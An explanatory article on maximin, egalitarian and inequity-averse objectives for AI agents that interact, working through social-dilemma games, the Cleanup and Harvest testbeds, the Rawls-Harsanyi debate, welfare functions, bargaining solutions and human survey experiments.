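# Maximin and egalitarian objectives for AI agents that interact

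## What goes wrong when AI agents with different goals meet?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as software that books a table or bids in an auction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly meet agents that act for other principals, and each agent's result then depends on what the others do. Maximin and egalitarian objectives, proposed for such meetings, make an agent's goal depend on other parties' results as well as its own. For example, an agent might try to make the lowest result in the group as high as possible. The ideas come from political philosophy and behavioural economics, and much of the evidence on how they work in machines comes from small simulated games.

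AI agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail. The survey uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome that leaves room to make one party better off at no cost to another, when their interests partly overlap and partly clash. Lawsuits and depleted fisheries both count. In a small-scale example from the survey, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This suits the user, but once many assistants do it, nobody can find a table.

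### Two agents, two choices

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of this problem. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table uses the payoffs from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* and lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
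| **First agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both agents are selfish, meaning that each one's objective counts only its own reward, the number the game gives it. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns the first agent a higher reward either way, so it does not need to guess what the second will do. The same is true for the second agent, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

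Mutual defection is also stable. Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium when no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both agents are defecting, one that switches to cooperation by itself lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Neither agent makes a mistake by defecting, and a cleverer selfish agent would presumably reach the same outcome sooner.

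Agents can sometimes escape the dilemma without changing their objectives. When the same two agents play repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Some decision theorists also argue that two very similar agents should expect to choose alike, which would leave only two possible outcomes, 3 each or 1 each. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI agents may often meet near-copies of themselves. Neither approach is reliable between strangers who meet once, which is part of the appeal of changing the agents' objectives.

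In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, and if both hunt hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, one where both cooperate by hunting stag and one where both defect by hunting hare. Which one they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to hunt stag.

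Both games are social dilemmas, situations in which each party may gain by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the exact conditions. Mutual cooperation must have a higher payoff than mutual defection, than cooperating with a defector, and than the average of exploiting and being exploited. At least one of two temptations must also be present. Under "greed", defecting on a cooperator has a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Under "fear", defecting on a defector has a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma contains both temptations (defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector), whereas the stag hunt contains only fear. A remedy for greed has to make exploitation less attractive, while a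 credible assurance about the other side may be enough to address fear.

### Dilemmas that last a thousand steps

Real agents rarely face a single choice between cooperating and defecting. A fishing fleet, for example, overfishes through thousands of small decisions, none of which is a betrayal in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore argue that cooperation is a property of policies, and often a matter of degree. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions given what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this rule by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When several agents do this in one shared world, the result is a Markov game. At every step, each agent sees part of the world, all of them act at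 once, the world changes, and each receives its own reward.

Researchers can measure whether such a game is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues did this with Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Hitting the rival earned no reward in itself, but agents trained where apples were scarce still learned to fire often, because removing the rival left all the apples to the shooter. Agents trained where apples were plentiful fired less. The researchers treated the aggressive policies as defectors and the peaceful ones as cooperators, and matched them against each other. The two-by-two table of average results had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

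Learning adds a further difficulty when defection benefits an agent immediately but does its damage much later. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) calls this an intertemporal dilemma. A learning algorithm has to link the defection to the later damage despite a lot of noise, while the other agents keep changing their behaviour as they learn. So a group can fail to cooperate because cooperating is not in its members' individual interest, or because it is and no agent ever discovers this. A new objective might help with either problem, but an experiment that reports only that the agents collected more apples does not show which one it helped with.

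### Cleanup and Harvest

Two test games recur throughout this literature. Hughes and colleagues built both for five agents on a grid, with a reward of 1 for each apple eaten.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste collects in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so some agent must clean the river before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no reward. In this version, an agent that cleans loses only time in the field, but the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is there to collect them. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a ten-agent version in which each shot of the cleaning beam also reduces the agent's reward by 1.

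In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, because apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby regrows one with probability 0.05 per step, so the wait is about 20 steps. With only one apple nearby, the probability is 0.005 and the wait is about 200 steps, a fifth of the 1,000-step episode. With none nearby, nothing ever grows there again. An agent that strips a patch keeps every apple it picks but shares the loss of future apples with four other agents. Discounting strengthens the incentive to strip the patch. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the default in Leibo and colleagues' games, an apple 200 steps away is worth 0.13 of an apple now.

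Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam. A hit takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Fines can deter free-riders, but each one lowers the group's total reward by 51 apples' worth, so a group that fines often may keep its orchard alive and still end with a low total. Papers differ in their number of agents, penalties and maps, so their raw scores are not comparable. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses seven agents in each game.

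Agents are tempted to defect for different reasons in the two games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster re-implementation of these and other games, pitted trained cooperators against trained defectors and found greed in Cleanup, where an agent does best by picking apples once enough others clean. It found fear in the open version of Harvest. There, an agent does better by holding back if everyone else does, but a single defector that takes the last apple of each patch badly hurts all the rest. An objective that works in one game may therefore well fail in the other. General capability has not made the games easy either. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in variants with hidden rules. Every team, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of GPT-6-Sol, exhausted the orchard, and in most teams fewer and fewer members did the cleaning.

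To score a group, researchers mostly use three measures. Total reward is the sum over all agents, which many papers divide by the number of steps. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the standard index of income inequality:

E = 1 − Σᵢⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ),

where N is the number of agents, Rᵢ is agent i's reward over the episode, and the double sum runs over all ordered pairs. The lowest individual reward is just the smallest Rᵢ. Three invented groups of five show how far the measures can come apart.

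| Group | Rewards | Total | Equality | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two always clean, three always eat | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All take turns | 60 each | 300 | 1 | 60 |
| All neglect the river | 10 each | 50 | 1 | 10 |

The first two groups have the same total reward and the last two have the same equality score, so neither measure alone can rank all three. Gallego reports an actual run in which every agent cleaned and none ate, giving a negative total and a perfect equality score of 1.00. The lowest reward ranks the three groups as most people probably would, but it doesn't reflect differences in reward among the agents above the bottom. For Harvest, many papers also report sustainability, the average step at which agents collect their rewards, because an early average means the orchard was depleted early.

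### Three remedies, and two meanings of "maximin"

The most direct fix would be to give every agent the group's total reward, which is the utilitarian objective. Hughes and colleagues list several drawbacks. An agent that is rewarded for its partners' work may learn to do nothing, and an agent that does work has trouble telling which of its actions raised the total. Agents trained this way also become specialized to the partners they train with. In realistic settings, the total may be unavailable, for example if the parties keep their rewards private.

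A maximin objective is to make the worst-off party's result as high as possible. Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward when its result differs from those of others. Reward sharing gives each agent a fixed share of what the other agents earn. All three raise a privacy problem, because each requires that someone can observe or transfer what the other parties receive.

The maximin objective is easy to confuse with the older game-theory idea of a maximin strategy. A player's maximin strategy is the one with the best worst-case payoff for that player, regardless of what the others get. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the worst payoff is 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the maximin strategy is to defect. The maximin objective instead ranks outcomes by the payoff of the worse-off agent. That payoff is 3 under mutual cooperation, 1 under mutual defection and 0 when only one agent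 cooperates, so the objective favours mutual cooperation.

Many researchers call the objective Rawlsian, after the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls told economists that the criterion of fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and he gave reasons for the first that did not rest on the second. They are easy to confuse because both maximise a minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* also acknowledges that Rawls's earlier book may have given the impression that one leads directly to the other.

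### Who sets the objectives?

A firm that runs fifty robots in one warehouse sets the objective of every one of them. If two robots face a prisoner's dilemma, the firm can choose the outcome it prefers. Similarly, in Gallego's experiments, a language model writes a single program that all the agents in the game run. As Gallego notes, the dilemma then becomes a problem of coordination and scheduling, and the resulting cooperation is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. Even agents that learn separately can have objectives set by someone else. Hughes and colleagues let five agents learn independently but chose the reward formula for each. Such results can show that a group does well under some objective, but not whether any member, or anyone it acts for, would choose to keep that objective.

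When two companies' purchasing agents bargain with each other, each company sets only its own agent's objective, and can change it after seeing how the other side behaves. Each company cares about improving its own result. If concern for others makes an agent's own result worse and benefits its counterpart, choosing the objectives can itself become a social dilemma, in which both companies might prefer that all agents show such concern but still deploy selfish ones. Hammond and colleagues conclude that a remedy that relies on modifying agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently.

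A developer whose model serves many principals at once, sometimes on both sides of the same deal, falls between these two cases. The developer does not set the principals' goals, but it does shape the dispositions the model brings to them. Hammond and colleagues think it may be feasible to use training to reduce tendencies that contribute to conflict, such as vengefulness or treating every gain as someone else's loss, even where nobody can adjust every agent's objective.

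## Why put the worst-off party first?

A designer who wants an agent to count other parties' results has to decide how to weigh those results against each other. Suppose an AI system can bring about one of three outcomes for three parties, with higher numbers meaning better results:

- X = (12, 12, 1)
- Y = (5, 5, 4)
- Z = (4, 4, 4)

X has by far the highest total, 25 against 14 and 12, but it leaves the third party with almost nothing. A maximin objective rules X out, so the first two parties each lose at least 7 so that the third can gain 3. John Rawls gave the best-known defence of such a trade, and the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known attack on it.

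### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would agree on if they had to settle the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. He called this imaginary situation the original position, and the missing knowledge the veil of ignorance. They look after their own interests, but they don't know whether they are rich or poor, talented or not, or what they want from life. Nobody can tailor a principle to suit themselves, so Rawls thought whatever they agreed on would be fair.

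The parties behind the veil start from equal shares, since none of them has grounds to claim more than the others. But they have no reason to refuse inequalities that could benefit everyone, such as higher pay that draws people into difficult and useful work. Because any of them might turn out to be at the bottom, they have reason to reject inequalities that leave the people there worse off. So they arrive at the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). In Rawls's full theory, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over this principle.

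Rawls argued that the parties should guard against the worst position, rather than gamble on a better one, because of three features of their situation. They have no basis for assigning probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept. The lack of probabilities doesn't justify maximin by itself. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without them, including maximin and minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best available result. That shortfall is 3 for X and 7 for Y, so minimax regret favours X. Rawls's case therefore depends heavily on the other two features. They seem plausible if one of the options might permit slavery, but much less so if the stakes are modest gains in income.

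Rawls also argued that people should agree only to what they could still honour once the veil lifts. Whoever ends up with 1 in outcome X may find it hard to accept that two others having 12 makes this fair. This argument doesn't depend on any rule for choosing under uncertainty.

Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society, his term for its main political, legal and economic institutions taken together. Scholars disagree about which institutions count. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only legally coercive institutions, while others look at how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. A reward formula for five agents picking apples is outside the basic structure on either view. Whether the principle suits an agent that represents one person is a further question.

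### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted the thought experiment, which he had used himself in the 1950s, but not Rawls's conclusion. He had the person choosing between societies assume an equal chance, 1/n, of taking each of the n positions and maximise expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. The average is 8.3 for X, 4.7 for Y and 4 for Z, so X is chosen.

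On this view, a person who prefers Y to X acts as if they were very likely to end up in third place. If the probability of third place is p, X is worth 12 − 11p and Y is worth 5 − p, so Y is better only when p is above 0.7. Strict maximin corresponds to a p of 1, or close to it, and Harsanyi saw no rational justification for assuming that.

Some of Harsanyi's counterexamples concern personal decisions. In one, a New Yorker who follows maximin turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane there might crash, however unlikely that is. This example counts only against maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, so it doesn't affect Rawls's other reasons for the difference principle.

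His medical example is harder to dismiss. A doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months at most. Under the difference principle, the dose goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. More generally, the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to any number of others, as long as none of them falls below that person. Cousins (2023) states formally in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* that, under egalitarian welfare, transfers from better-off to worse-off parties count as improvements however much is wasted.

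Rawls replied that denying someone a benefit because others would gain more from it treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that, if so, refusing one person's urgent need for the sake of another's trivial one would do this even more clearly. In his 1974 paper, Rawls also argued that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to deciding how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept because a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and he asked what number of people could separate micro from macro.

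Harsanyi seems right that the scale of a decision alone cannot determine whether maximin applies. A better answer for Rawls is that he identified the worst-off group by its lifetime prospects for things like income and wealth, so a terminal illness does not by itself put someone in it. But neither this answer nor the appeal to scale helps a designer who writes a minimum into an agent's reward, since that applies maximin to the sort of small decision that Rawls excluded.

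The dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi may not have a technical solution. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces it to different moral ideals. On his reading, Rawls refuses to use probabilities in order to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being anyone in order to model an impersonal concern for everyone.

### Levelling down

Maximin also differs from valuing equality for its own sake. Z is equal and Y is not, yet Y is better for two parties and worse for none. If equality is good in itself, moving from Y to Z improves things in at least one respect, even though nobody gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection.

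Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so Z is better in one respect but worse overall. For an AI agent, whether Z is worse overall depends on how much weight its objective gives to equality. If the objective is the total minus λ times the sum of the gaps between each pair of parties, Y scores 14 − 2λ and Z scores 12. With λ above 1, the agent would choose Z, giving up two units of benefit to make everyone equal.

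Parfit's alternative was to give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. This view gives no reason to level down. Comparing outcomes only by their minimum gives no reason to level down or to avoid it, because Y and Z have the same minimum.

### The welfare functions

A welfare function combines all parties' results into one number to maximise. Here uᵢ is party i's result, and u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍N₎ are the same results sorted from lowest to highest.

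| Welfare function | Formula | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ uᵢ | 25 | 14 | 12 | X |
| Nash product | Π uᵢ | 144 | 100 | 64 | X |
| Minimum | min uᵢ | 1 | 4 | 4 | Y and Z tie |
| Leximin | compare u₍₁₎, then u₍₂₎, and so on | 1, 12, 12 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | Y |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Σ wₖu₍ₖ₎ | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | X |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | Σ wₖu₍ₖ₎ | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Y |
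| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) | −1.17 | −0.65 | −0.75 | Y |

Leximin compares outcomes by how well the worst-off party does, then breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, and so on upwards. Rawls favoured it where comparing only the worst-off leaves a tie. When results vary continuously, no formula that gives each outcome a single score can reproduce leximin's ranking. This makes it awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a number to maximise.

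The generalised Gini function is a weighted sum of the parties' results, with the largest weight on the lowest result and smaller weights on higher ones. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, require the weights to be positive and strictly decreasing. Equal weights would give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest result would give the minimum. The choice between X and Y flips when the weight on the lowest result passes 0.7. This is the same figure as in Harsanyi's calculation, because each weight works like the probability of landing at that rank.

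That link also gives the Gini function a philosophical interpretation. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) describes the philosopher Lara Buchak's version of the original position, in which the parties consider every position they might occupy as well as their attitudes to risk. They choose a form of utilitarianism that weights people's interests by rank. Cousins gets a similar result from a game in which one player designs a world and an adversary decides who in it the designer will become. An unrestricted adversary always picks the worst position, so the designer should maximise the minimum. Against weaker adversaries, the designer should maximise a Gini function or the sum.

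The Nash product responds to proportional changes. Moving from Y to X divides the third party's result by 4 and multiplies each of the other two by 2.4. Since 2.4 × 2.4 is 5.76, which is more than 4, the product goes up. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of logarithms.

Alpha-fairness comes from networking, where engineers use it to share out bandwidth. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) apply it to Cleanup and a version of Harvest in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At α = 1 the formula becomes Σ ln uᵢ, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does. It approaches the sum as α falls to 0 and the minimum as α grows without limit. A small gain to a party at level u is weighted in proportion to 1/u^α, so with α = 2 a gain to a party at 1 counts sixteen times as much as the same gain to a party at 4. In the example, Y overtakes X at an α of about 1.17.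 Z does not overtake Y at any finite α, because every party's gain still has some weight.

When results depend on chance, a designer must also decide whether to apply the welfare function before or after averaging. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two parties 10 and the other nothing. Each expects 5, so the minimum expected result is 5, but the lower actual result is always 0. Siddique and colleagues argue for applying welfare to expected results. This approach suits parties who meet often enough for luck to even out, but is harder to defend for a single high-stakes decision.

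### Comparing one party's welfare with another's

Comparing sums requires a unit of benefit to mean the same for every party, and comparing minimums requires a way to tell who is worse off. Suppose the third party reports its results on a scale with numbers ten times as large. X becomes (12, 12, 10), Y becomes (5, 5, 40) and Z becomes (4, 4, 40). The actual outcomes are the same, but Y now has the largest sum and X the largest minimum, the reverse of before. X still has the largest Nash product, because rescaling one party's results multiplies every product by the same factor.

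In games like Harvest, the designer avoids the problem of comparing welfare across agents by rewarding them all in apples, but human welfare has no such common unit. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) point out that a rise from 6 to 7 on a life satisfaction scale may not mean the same thing for different people. They tried to anchor the scale by having respondents rate the same five fictional lives.

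Rawls largely compared people's shares of broadly useful goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than their welfare. Harsanyi thought we could in principle compare welfare by imagining ourselves in another person's circumstances and with that person's tastes. He based this on the assumption that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. The assumption may help when comparing two human principals, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the reward numbers of two separately built AI agents. Harsanyi granted that maximin needs less detailed welfare comparisons than utilitarianism, and for that reason he thought maximin was a useful approximation in studies of taxation.

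### Bargaining from a disagreement point

Parties who negotiate can also walk away, and what each party gets without an agreement is called the disagreement point. If the first party could get 6 on its own, it would refuse both Y and Z. A maximin objective that leaves out the disagreement point would then select a deal that the first party would reject.

John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Ehud Kalai's egalitarian solution instead gives all parties the largest possible equal gains over that point. Suppose a buyer and a supplier both get 0 without a deal, and each unit the supplier gives up is worth 2 to the buyer. If the buyer gains a, the supplier gains 6 − a/2.

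| | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 12 | 0 |
| Nash | 6 | 3 |
| Kalai | 4 | 4 |
| Nash, if the supplier can get 2 elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Kalai, if the supplier can get 2 elsewhere | 2.7 | 4.7 |

A better alternative helps the supplier under both solutions. An objective that maximised the lower final result would choose 4 each in both cases, because it ignores what each party would get without a deal. The disagreement point can also change the outcome in the opening example. If the third party can get 1 without a deal, X gives it no gain, so the product of gains is 0 and Nash's solution picks Y.

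Kalai's solution has an advantage over Nash's: it guarantees that neither party loses when better deals become possible. But it works only if both parties' gains are measured in a common unit. If the buyer halves all its numbers, Nash's deal stays the same, while Kalai's changes from a gain of 4 each to 6 for the buyer and 3 for the supplier, measured on the original scale. So a buyer who expects an agent to use Kalai's solution has a reason to understate its gains.

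### What people want from an AI that serves several people

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101 of them. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping the members with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others afterwards.

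In four of the five studies, people behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew their position. The odds of that choice were 9.3 times as high in the first study, with a wide margin of error (2.7 to 37.6), and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in two larger, preregistered studies. Participants then received a new position and chose again. In the second study, 66% of veil participants who had chosen to help the worst off did so again when it was against their interest, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The corresponding figures for choices to maximise the harvest were 29% and 33%.

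Concern for fairness seems to explain more of this than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. People may mention fairness to justify a choice they made for other reasons. Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 UK adults, who were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

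The fifth study found no significant effect of the veil on choices. It replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording of those descriptions may partly explain the effects in the other studies. No outside team appears to have published a replication. In related experiments, choices behind a veil tend to be more generous, though some studies find mixed effects or none, according to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024).

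Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked what a hotel manager should serve two guests who like different drinks. Participants saw 20 tables, each listing four drinks with scores for how much each guest would enjoy them. The researchers worked out which rule best described each participant's choices. The table shows three of the experiment's five versions.

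| Who chooses the drink | Participants | Maximin | Highest sum | Highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant as manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% |
| Manager, with the participant as one unknown guest | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% |

Maximin was the most common rule in every version, but a smaller share of participants used it behind the veil of ignorance, where Rawls would have expected it to do well, than in any other version. Some participants there treated the choice as a gamble, saying, for example, that one of the guests might as well be very happy. The samples were small, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. When participants served the same guests two or three drinks, they mostly maximised the worse-off guest's total across all the drinks, which allows the guests to take turns being favoured.

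The drinks task doesn't test Harsanyi's objection, because choosing the maximin drink lowered the total only a little. In the example that Gates and colleagues give, the maximin drink had a total of 13 and the best total was 15. People may well stop putting the worst-off party first when helping it makes the others lose far more.

Both experiments also left out compromises that people might have preferred. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a rule for distributing income. The options included maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, and maximising the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this research found support for the last of these, which protects the worst off only up to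 the guaranteed minimum.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, found support for another middle option, the Nash product. Participants chose between three health proposals that affected three equal groups. When the highest product and the highest sum belonged to different proposals, 54% to 76% of answers matched the product, depending on which charts participants saw, and 11% to 18% matched the sum. However, the main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, and with those values the proposal with the highest product also has the highest minimum. The result therefore counts against the sum, but it can't distinguish the product from maximin except where proposals tie for the highest minimum.

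## How does each objective change a two-player game?

Changing an agent's objective changes how it values a game's rewards, but not the rewards themselves. To work out the effect, we replace each of the agent's payoffs with the number it now tries to maximise, then find its best reply to each move its partner could make. An agent can score well on its own objective while its principal gets nothing, so the agent's score and the principal's payoff both matter. We first assume that two agents meet once, choose at the same time and know each other's objectives.

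### The formulas

Let x be the agent's own reward and y its partner's. A maximin agent maximises whichever of the two is smaller. Under reward sharing, the agent maximises

U = (1 − w)x + wy,

where w is the weight on the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this formula for an agent that simply values its partner's reward, so nothing changes hands. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use it for a contract under which both agents really do hand over a share w of what they earn. The difference matters a good deal when the partner is selfish.

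The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted one model to explain why people share fairly in some laboratory games and act selfishly in others. For two players it is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The envy weight α is the penalty for each unit by which the agent is behind, and the guilt weight β is the penalty for each unit by which it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that 0 ≤ β < 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, a person who is ahead would be willing to throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. With more than two players, each penalty is averaged over the other players,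 and gaps among those players don't count.

All these objectives belong to one family. When an inequity-averse agent is ahead, its objective is (1 − β)x + βy, which is reward sharing with w = β. When it is behind, its objective is (1 + α)x − αy, so a higher reward for the partner lowers the objective. With no envy (α = 0) and a guilt level of β = 1, the objective is the smaller of x and y, which is maximin. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out this level of guilt for people.

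| Objective | Weight on partner when ahead | Weight on partner when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Reward sharing | w | w |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | β | −α |

The agent's own reward takes the rest of the weight, so that the two add up to 1.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The next table shows how four agents score each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The inequity-averse agent has α = 1 and β = 0.6, values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed are common among people.

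| Agent's move, partner's move | Selfish | Sharing, w = 0.5 | Maximin | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under reward sharing, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, which is worthwhile if w is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile if w is above 0.2. An agent with w above 0.4 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does. Two such agents get 3 each, but a selfish partner defects and gets 5 while the agent gets 0. The agent still has no reason to change its move, because at w = 0.5 it values this outcome at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1.

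When the weight w is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. A designer who raises w gradually from zero would therefore make the agent exploitable before making it a dependable partner.

A contract avoids this because it changes the partner's incentives too. If both agents must give each other half their rewards, a defector who earns 5 against a cooperator keeps only 2.5. It would keep 3 if both cooperated, so even a selfish partner cooperates. Willis and colleagues note that the contract needs a common currency and some means of enforcement, and changing one agent's objective doesn't provide them.

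The maximin agent answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so a game between two such agents has the same two equilibria as a stag hunt: both cooperate or both defect. In a strict stag hunt, however, a lone defector does at least as well as two defectors do, whereas the maximin agent scores lone defection at 0 and mutual defection at 1. A selfish partner still defects, so the maximin agent avoids exploitation by defecting too, but it doesn't get its partner to cooperate, and both get 1.

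Guilt has much the same effect. Against a cooperator, the inequity-averse agent gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when β is above 0.4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the general cutoff as the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the resulting gap in payoffs, here 2/5. No amount of guilt makes the agent cooperate with a partner certain to defect, because cooperating would leave it behind and guilt applies only when it is ahead. With β above 0.4, this game also has the two equilibria of a stag hunt.

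If the agents move in turn, a conditional cooperator can do better against a selfish partner. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a selfish first mover gains by cooperating when the second mover feels enough guilt, because the first mover then gets 3 rather than 1. A maximin second mover creates the same incentive. A reward-sharing second mover with w above 0.4 cooperates whatever the first mover does, so a selfish first mover defects and gets 5. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experimental studies in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

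### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Swerving counts as cooperation. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0. The only change from the prisoner's dilemma is that mutual defection is worse than swerving when the other driver doesn't.

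| Agent's move, partner's move | Selfish | Sharing, w = 0.5 | Maximin | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Swerve, drive on | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Drive on, swerve | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Drive on, drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This small change makes the maximin agent exploitable. Swerving raises the lower of the two rewards from 1 to 3 if the partner swerves, and from 0 to 1 if the partner drives on, so the agent always swerves. A selfish partner therefore drives on and gets 5, while the maximin agent gets 1.

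A selfish agent would also swerve if it were certain that its partner would not. But its partner cannot rely on it to swerve, because it might drive on in the hope of getting 5. If two selfish agents randomise, each swerves a third of the time in equilibrium and gets 1.67 on average. Being predictable puts a maximin agent at a disadvantage against a selfish one, but helps it against another maximin agent, since both swerve for certain and get 3 each.

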